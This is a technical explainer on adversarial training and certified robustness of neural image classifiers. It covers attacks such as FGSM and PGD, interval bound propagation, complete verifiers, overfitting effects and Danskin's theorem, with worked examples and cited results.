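# Adversarial training and its effect on certified robustness

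## Adversarial examples, worst-case loss and robustness certificates

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input, usually in place of the original. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated size to a particular input can alter a trained model's answer. Adversarially trained networks typically hold up well against attacks, yet their robustness remains hard to prove, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*.

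In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find a very small change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. Random noise does much less damage. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while the examples crafted against a given model reduced its accuracy to zero.

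Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the way small changes add up across many inputs. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, and an attacker can move each input by at most ε, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels in an image, even if the change to each pixel is too small to see. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when an attacker could move each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

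### The perturbation set and three losses

Any proof about such attacks requires a perturbation set C(x), which contains every altered version of the input x that the attacker is allowed to use. Most papers define this set as all inputs within a radius ε of x under some norm. The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, limits the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

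A classifier f gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Its loss L(f(x), t) is large when the scores favour classes other than the true label t. The worst-case loss is the highest value the loss reaches anywhere in the perturbation set:

L\*(x, t) = max over x′ in C(x) of L(f(x′), t)

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the goal of robust training as finding the weights that minimise the expected worst-case loss. A deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, so nobody can compute the worst case exactly at every training step. Training therefore uses a lower or upper bound on it instead.

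An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes repeated gradient steps to raise the loss while staying inside the perturbation set C(x). The point x_adv it returns lies in C(x), so the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the set, but it can be lower. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found nothing that changed the label. Exhaustive search over the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a two. For logistic regression under an ℓ∞ limit, the lower bound equals the maximum because the single step described by Goodfellow and colleagues gives the worst-case perturbation.

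The one from above comes from bounds on the scores. Write z_i for the margin by which the true class beats class i. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends on the scores only through these margins:

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−z_i)), summed over the wrong classes i

The loss rises whenever a margin shrinks. Suppose an algorithm computes, for each wrong class, a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in C(x). Putting those numbers into the formula gives a loss at least as high as the true maximum, and this is the verified loss. Together:

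adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand term, certified training minimises the right-hand one, and combined objectives use both. Reducing the upper bound forces the worst-case loss down with it, but reducing the lower bound may not, since the adversarial loss can be small merely because the attack failed to find the worst perturbation. However, the upper bounds in common use are loose, and De Palma and colleagues note that networks trained on them are easy to verify but have poor accuracy on ordinary inputs.

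If the verified loss at an input is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the sum in the formula is below 1, so every margin is positive and the input is certified.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally demanding way to get such bounds. It replaces each number in the network with a range and passes the ranges through layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, a range with centre μ and half-width r becomes one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the function max(0, v) that most of these networks apply at each neuron, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

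Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The network is y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both inputs lie in [−1, 1].

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
2. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives [0, 2].
3. Subtracting from 2 gives 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2].

This three-line proof shows that y ≥ 0 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. If y is the margin of the true class over one rival class, then no allowed input gives the rival a higher score than the true class. The bound is exact here because x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 0.

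Interval bound propagation (IBP) can fail to prove a property that is true. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a toy network with two hidden neurons, y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie in [−2, 2] and the goal is to prove that y > −5. Each ReLU has the range [0, 4], and IBP treats the two ranges as independent, so it can only show that y ≥ −8. The true minimum is −4, because one neuron is on only when the other is off.

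If y + 5 is the margin in a two-class problem, the true smallest margin is 1 and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. An attack that stopped too early, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, would give a margin of 3 and an adversarial loss of 0.05. IBP can only guarantee a margin of −3, which gives a verified loss of 3.05. The network is robust on this set because its worst-case loss is below the threshold of 0.693, but IBP cannot certify it.

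### Verifiers, and why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove a model robust at an input. Every verifier must be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in its perturbation set. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the model is robust at the input. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), explains that an incomplete verifier such as IBP may fail to certify a robust input, so "not verified" can mean either a vulnerable model or a loose bound. The survey also distinguishes deterministic verifiers from probabilistic ones, whose soundness holds only with a chosen high probability such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, is probabilistic.

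Most modern complete verifiers use branch and bound. The algorithm first uses a fast method to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. If an attack finds an input with a negative margin, the property is false and the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each half, discarding any half whose lower bound is positive. It can split on the range of an input or on the state of an unstable ReLU, a neuron that could be either on or off within the perturbation set.

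One split, on the sign of x₁ + x₂, is enough for the two-neuron network. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron is off, so y = −(x₁ + x₂) and its minimum is −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off, so y = x₁ + x₂ and its minimum is again −4. Both minimums are above −5, which proves the property that IBP could not.

The trouble is the number of cases. Each unstable ReLU can double it, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ subproblems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no clever trick is likely to remove this growth in general, because the underlying problem is NP-complete: it is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Their argument encodes one of those problems, 3-SAT, as a neural network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the question is whether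 some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input equal to 0 or 1, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which equals 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The last layer adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly decide which outputs a ReLU network can reach could quickly solve 3-SAT.

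The original proof had two gaps. The construction meant to force the network's continuous inputs close to 0 or 1 did not quite work, and the argument that the problem is in NP lacked a step. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, so the whole problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

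NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which made checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases infeasible, but their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. Even approximate verification is hard in general, however. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could.

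### Three measures of accuracy

Evaluations report accuracy and robustness as percentages of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a given radius. It requires both because a certificate shows only that the prediction is constant over the perturbation set, and that prediction may be wrong.

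For the same model and perturbation set, certified accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy. An input counts towards certified accuracy only if the model is proven to label every point in the perturbation set correctly. No attack within that set can then succeed, so the input also counts towards empirical robust accuracy. The true share of robust inputs lies between the two figures. For a network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mao and colleagues measured 67.49% clean, 56.10% empirical robust and 55.99% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, leaving the robustness of only 0.11% of the test images undecided.

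Attacks can also be used to test a verifier for bugs, since an attack that succeeds on a certified input proves the verifier or its code wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) runs this check on its certified models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and finds no such attack.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In 2023 De Palma and colleagues compared the best results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which were 57.70% empirical robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 9.54% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 on a shrunken version of the images. The certified figure is far lower even though the attack radius is a quarter as large. Because the two models were trained separately, the gap could arise because the second model is less robust, because the proofs are weak, or both.

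### What training can and cannot change

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a certifier as sound for an arbitrary classifier if, whenever it certifies an input, the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that input. Neither this definition nor the IBP calculation above, which used only the weights, the bias and the input ranges, depends on how the network was trained. A sound certificate for an adversarially trained network therefore gives the same guarantee as one for a network trained with IBP or with no regard for robustness.

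Training can change how many inputs a verifier certifies, and at what radius, in two ways. It can change the function so that more inputs are robust, and it can change how hard that robustness is to prove. Both toy networks satisfy the property being verified, but IBP finds the exact minimum of one and misses the minimum of the other by 4, although the networks differ only in architecture and weights. Adversarial training could therefore make a network both more robust and harder to verify, so its certified accuracy could rise or fall.

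A complete verifier with unlimited time would remove the second effect, because certified accuracy would then equal the true share of inputs that are classified correctly and robustly. But real evaluations have a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image before switching to a looser method, and counted any image still unresolved as vulnerable.

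## How adversarial examples are used in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, draws a small random batch of training examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Adversarial training keeps this loop and puts an attack inside it. One step runs like this:

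1. Draw a batch of inputs x with labels t.
2. Freeze the weights θ and run an attack on each input to get x_adv.
3. Freeze x_adv, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and update them: θ ← θ − η∇_θ L(f_θ(x_adv), t), averaged over the batch. The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

The weights change after every batch, so old adversarial examples go out of date. The attack has to run again in every epoch (each pass through the training set).

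### FGSM and PGD

The attack in step 2 can be very cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a single move, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t))

The gradient used to compute x_adv is taken with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so x_adv is normally at a corner of the ℓ∞ perturbation set. That corner is close to the worst point if the loss is close to linear across the set, but it may not be if the loss curves.

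PGD takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_k), t)))

Π moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and forty steps of 0.01 for the handwritten digits of MNIST at ε = 0.3. They started each attack at a random point in the perturbation set and considered multiple restarts per batch unnecessary because each epoch uses a new random start.

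To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Madry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about other gradient attacks but, as they acknowledge, weaker evidence about the true maximum, because isolated higher peaks could still exist. PGD missed such a peak on the image of an eight that Gowal and colleagues studied.

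Ordinary training takes one forward pass (to compute the outputs) and one backward pass (to compute the gradient) per batch. FGSM training takes two of each, one pair for the pixels and one for the weights. PGD with N steps takes N + 1 pairs, so seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, which fits this count. "Free" adversarial training took 13 seconds per epoch because it gets both gradients from the same backward pass, but it needed many more epochs.

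Step 3 holds x_adv fixed, even though new weights would lead to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if x_adv exactly maximises the loss and the loss is continuously differentiable. It implies that the gradient at the worst point then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that neither condition holds here, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. They relied on the fact that the training loss fell steadily anyway, and proofs of convergence need further assumptions. Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiating through the attack instead. FGSM provides no useful gradient for this, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, and the smoother attacks they tried regularised the network much less.

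### One step on a linear model

For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1) and no bias. For the input x = (1, 1) with label t = +1, the margin is z = t(w·x) = 2 − 1 = 1, and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) is about 0.31.

If the attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2, FGSM lowers the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The result is (0.8, 1.2), where the margin is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. No allowed input gives a higher loss, because the attacker can reduce a linear model's margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

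The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −t·x/(1 + e^z), evaluated at the input used in the step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two possible steps compare as follows.

| | Step on the clean input | Step on the attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Input used | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| Multiplier 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| New weights | (2.13, −0.87) | (2.16, −0.76) |
| New clean margin | 1.27 | 1.40 |
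| New worst-case margin at ε = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Largest ε with a positive margin | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Most of the advantage comes from the multiplier. The attacked input has a higher loss, so it produces a longer step. A clean step with the same multiplier would have reached a worst-case margin of 0.80. The remaining 0.02 comes from the direction of the step, which shrinks ‖w‖₁ from 3 to 2.92, so an attack reduces the margin by less.

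Because the attack is exact, the worst-case margin of 0.82 is also a certificate that no change of up to 0.2 per coordinate can flip the answer. For a linear model, the adversarial loss, the worst-case loss and the IBP loss are equal, so adversarial training and certified training are the same. They differ only when the network has hidden layers.

This procedure minimises the loss ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − t(w·x + b))). Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which the label t also multiplies ε‖w‖₁, which is correct only for t = +1. The loss resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm and its effect fades once the margin is large. In their MNIST experiments with a deeper network, adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well, while an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% training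 error.

### What to do with the clean inputs

Training can use the clean inputs alongside the attacked ones or drop them. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the two:

α·L(f(x), t) + (1 − α)·L(f(x_adv), t), with α = 0.5

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trains networks to minimise a weighted average of clean loss and adversarial loss, so a network can lower the average by reducing one loss at the expense of the other. The mixture was meant to regularise networks as well as make them robust. On MNIST, it cut the clean test error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network, it cut the error on fast gradient sign method (FGSM) examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

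Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images from ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave each of these a weight of 0.3 in the loss, so the adversarial half carried only about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a new perturbation size ε at random for each image, because they had found that a fixed ε made the network robust only to that value.

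Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean inputs and trained on L(f(x_adv), t) alone, which corresponds directly to minimising the worst-case loss. This also limits the loss on clean inputs, because the clean input x belongs to its own perturbation set and so the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. Even so, their wide CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on clean inputs, reaching 87.3% with adversarial training compared with 95.2% with ordinary training.

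Kurakin and colleagues used single-step attacks to compare training on a half-and-half mixture of clean and adversarial examples with training on adversarial examples alone, and the mixture looked better. Replacing the whole batch lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and barely changed accuracy on attacked images (75.8% against 75.4% at ε = 16/255). However, a network trained on the mixture scored 1.5% against an iterative attack at the same ε, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach makes a network robust.

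TRADES, the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the clean loss but changes what the attack is for. It starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a place where its answer changes. TRADES gives each part its own term:

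L(f(x), t) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in C(x) of L(f(x), f(x′))

The second term measures how much the output at x′ differs from the output at x. It does not involve the true label, so the attack maximizes this difference whether or not the clean prediction is right. At x′ = x the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so PGD would never move if it started there. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

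The penalty, like a certificate, depends only on whether the classifier's answer stays constant, not on whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line whose labels alternate in bands of width ε. A classifier that follows the bands makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it everywhere. One that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked. Raising 1/λ moves the solution from the first classifier towards the second. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 0.1 to 5 raised empirical robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

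A low TRADES penalty still does not prove that a deep network is robust, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case disagreement between the network's clean and adversarial predictions. Only benchmarks can show how much these clean-loss terms help or hurt certified accuracy.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The training curve does not show the failure, because SGD uses only the loss on the FGSM examples, which becomes small while the worst-case loss becomes large.

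Kurakin and colleagues had found a related effect, which they called label leaking. Their FGSM-trained ImageNet network classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8/255 but only 76.6% of clean ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute a single, predictable step, which leaves a trace of that label in the pixels that a network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the label or took many steps.

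Wong and colleagues showed how much depends on small choices. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean input, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
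| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They attribute the failures to too narrow a range of training examples. FGSM from the clean input changes each pixel by exactly ε, as does a step of 2ε from any starting point after clipping. The network therefore never trains on examples in which some pixels change by less than ε. A random start with a shorter step produces such examples.

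"Fast is better than free" describes random-start FGSM as being as effective as PGD, which slightly overstates its results, since FGSM trailed PGD by 4.6 points. The robustness was real, at least on small networks, where an exact verifier certified 96.8% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 for an FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

Random starts prevent the collapse only at moderate ε. Later methods add stronger noise. *N-FGSM*, for example, draws its starting point from a box twice as wide and skips the clipping. Other remedies adapt the step size to each example or add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each input, and *SORA* (2026) surveys several of these families. A safeguard that takes little compute is to run PGD periodically on a few training images and stop training when accuracy drops. This preserved 38.9% accuracy in the first setting in the table.

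Catastrophic overfitting is still an open problem. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that single-step methods are still susceptible to it and compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the overfitting to weight drift. These accounts could all be true, since they describe the overfitting at different levels.

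Catastrophic overfitting also matters for certificates. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured the IBP loss of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that it fell as the training attack took more steps. As ε grew, the loss rose for N-FGSM but fell for PGD with five or ten steps. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making networks more locally linear, so that outputs change more evenly around each input and the bounds are tighter. A lower IBP loss does not by itself certify a network, however. They also found that training with a single-step attack and IBP bounds together could prevent catastrophic overfitting.

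### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it can gradually reduce robustness in adversarial training, even with strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, test error under PGD fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

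They called this robust overfitting, a gap between accuracy on training images and test images under the same attack that develops gradually. Catastrophic overfitting is instead a gap between accuracy under a weak attack and under a strong one, and it appears even on the training images.

The best remedy they found was early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules, regularisation and most data augmentation did no better, although extra unlabelled data sometimes did better. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used early stopping in 2014, deciding when to stop based on the error on attacked validation images.

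Early stopping also explains most of TRADES's apparent improvement in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% for TRADES, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early and got 56.8%. They picked the best checkpoint using the test set, which inflates the figure, but the TRADES result relied on the same kind of choice. When TRADES was trained to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

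Certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy, so training that CIFAR-10 network to the end lowers the maximum share of test images that any verifier could certify from 56.8% to 48.6%. Mao and colleagues found that published settings for certified training often overfitted too, and they increased L1 regularisation until training and validation performance roughly matched.

### Batch normalisation with two kinds of input

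Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance. During training these statistics come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At test time the layer uses fixed running averages instead. Anyone training with a loss that combines clean and attacked images has to choose which statistics to use for each.

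Kurakin and colleagues recommended mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested that advice on ImageNet with a far stronger attack, 2,000 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255. Under this attack, a network trained on the mixture had 20.9% accuracy, while one trained only on adversarial images had 39.2%.

Sharing normalisation layers between clean and attacked images can make a network trained on both less robust, because the two kinds of image have quite different means and variances and one set of statistics fits neither well. When Xie and Yuille gave each kind its own normalisation layers and shared the rest of the network, training on the mixture reached 38.3% accuracy on attacked images, using the layers for attacked images. With group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, it reached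 39.0%, and clean accuracy was 67.5%, against 62.3% for training on attacked images alone. The problem depends on the size of the attack, and at ε = 8/255 a network with shared normalisation layers was also robust.

Using separate layers for clean and attacked images effectively creates two classifiers that share their filters. Nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so it is unclear which classifier to use, and a certificate for one does not cover the other. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) therefore uses the extra layers only in training and afterwards keeps the set for attacked images. The extra layers can instead be used to improve clean accuracy, as in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which treats attacked images as additional training data.

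Mao and colleagues found a subtler mistake in published code for certified training. In batch normalization, the attack and the robust loss typically used running averages, while the clean loss used statistics from the current batch. The weighted sum of the two losses was therefore not the loss of any single network. According to Mao and colleagues, this prevented training on a combination of the two. Their library sets the statistics once per batch and uses them for the attack and every loss.

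Xie and Yuille found that even in a network trained only on attacked images, the batch variance in some channels had not settled to its running average by the end of training, so the network they tested differed from the one they had trained. Training with the running averages for the last ten epochs raised accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation.

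## What theory proves about training on adversarial examples

Each step of adversarial training lowers the loss at one attacked input, but the goal is to lower the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. The theorems about the method concern the gap between these two losses, and most need strong assumptions to close it.

### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one training input, as a function of the weights θ. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, is the usual justification for holding the attacked input fixed during the weight update. It gives the directional derivatives of φ. The directional derivative φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ changes as the weights start to move in the direction h. Suppose the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies continuously with both the weights and the input. Then

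φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst inputs x\* of h · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x\*), t)

The maximum runs over every input that attains the highest loss. If only one input attains it, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the ordinary loss gradient at that input. Any shift in the worst input has no first-order effect on φ, because no small allowed move away from a maximum raises the loss.

Mądry and colleagues state a stronger corollary, that the negative gradient at any worst input is a descent direction for φ, whether or not other inputs tie with it. Their proof checks the loss in the wrong direction. If g is the gradient at one worst input, the theorem gives φ′(θ; g) ≥ ‖g‖², so moving along +g raises the worst-case loss. If φ were differentiable, moving along −g would then lower it. But a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |w| does at w = 0. Along −g the theorem gives only φ′(θ;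 −g) ≥ −‖g‖², so the worst-case loss could still rise.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of the co-authors, gives a very short counterexample, φ(w) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of wδ, which equals |w|. At w = 0, every δ attains the maximum. For δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and a step against it raises φ from 0 to the length of the step. However, w = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the loss there.

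### A step that makes a classifier less robust

A linear classifier shows the same failure at a point where the loss can still fall. Suppose it has weights w = (0, 1) and no bias, the input x = (0, 1) has label +1, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.6. The attacker lowers the second coordinate to 0.4, which cuts the margin from 1 to 0.4. The first weight is zero, so changing the first coordinate doesn't affect the margin, and every input (s, 0.4) with s between −0.6 and 0.6 is an equally effective worst-case attack.

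Suppose the attack returns (0.6, 0.4), and training takes one step on the logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.5. The last column of the table shows a step along the average of the gradients at two of the tied inputs.

| | Before | Step at (0.6, 0.4) | Step averaging (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0, 1) | (0.12, 1.08) | (0, 1.08) |
| Loss at (0.6, 0.4) | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.500 |
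| Loss at (−0.6, 0.4) | 0.513 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.513 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Largest ε with a positive margin | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The single-input step lowers the loss at (0.6, 0.4) by making the first weight positive, which the attacker can exploit by moving the first coordinate the other way. A smaller learning rate does not help. If c is the learning rate times the logistic multiplier, the worst-case margin after the step is 0.4 − 0.2c, which is below 0.4 for every positive c. These margins are exact for a linear model, so the last row is also the largest radius that a verifier could certify. One step of adversarial training with a perfect attack has reduced that radius by a tenth.

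PGD would often take this bad step. The loss has no slope along the first coordinate, so PGD leaves that coordinate at its random starting value. The worst-case loss then rises whenever |s| exceeds about 0.27, which happens for five in nine random starts. FGSM from the clean input leaves the first coordinate at 0 and happens to take a good step.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If the first weight is 0.01 instead of 0, only one input is the worst case and Danskin's gradient is correct. But a step with the same learning rate moves the weight past zero to −0.11, and the worst-case margin falls from 0.394 to 0.366. Near-ties seem to be common in neural networks. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* plots attacks on the same image from different starting points. The attacks end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

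### Combining several attacked inputs

Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the calculation:

1. Run the attack from several starting points to get M adversarial examples, and compute the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to the weights at each.
2. Find non-negative coefficients a_i, summing to 1, that make the combined vector Σ a_i g_i as short as possible.
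3. Divide the combined vector by its length and step against it.

If g\* is that shortest combination, then g_i · g\* ≥ ‖g\*‖² for every i. So unless g\* is zero, a small enough step along −g\* lowers the loss at all M inputs. In the linear example, the first coordinates of the two gradients cancel, which gives the last column of the table. We left out the division by length there so that the columns are comparable. The theory requires the full set of worst inputs, but a handful of attacks finds only a sample of them.

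On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, and made training more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. PGD still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are the usual kind, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

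Part of the reason may be that an algorithm can converge without descending at every step. When φ is convex in the weights, as it is for the linear classifier, the gradient at any single worst input is a subgradient, the slope of a line or plane that touches φ and never rises above it. If the learning rate shrinks suitably, subgradient steps bring the weights closer to the optimum on average, even when some raise the loss. A deep network's worst-case loss is not convex in its weights, so this is only a partial explanation.

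*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* also gives reason for caution about step 3. It applied DDi to a classifier of film reviews, whose accuracy under a word-substitution attack was 61%, but only 23% when the attack used rescaled scores. A model trained on clean reviews, with the same division by gradient length, fell from 53% to 21%. The division had pushed the classifier's average confidence to 99.97%, which shrank the changes in score that guide an attack's search. A sound verifier would not have overestimated robustness in this way, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest.

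### How accurate the attack has to be

Danskin's formula requires inputs that maximize the loss, which an attack may not find. For ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a more general version of the theorem still requires at least one such input. If the attack finds a different input, the gradient can be zero and training can stall. For example, with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), an attacked input whose margin z is above 1 has zero loss and zero gradient, even if the network misclassifies another input in the same perturbation set.

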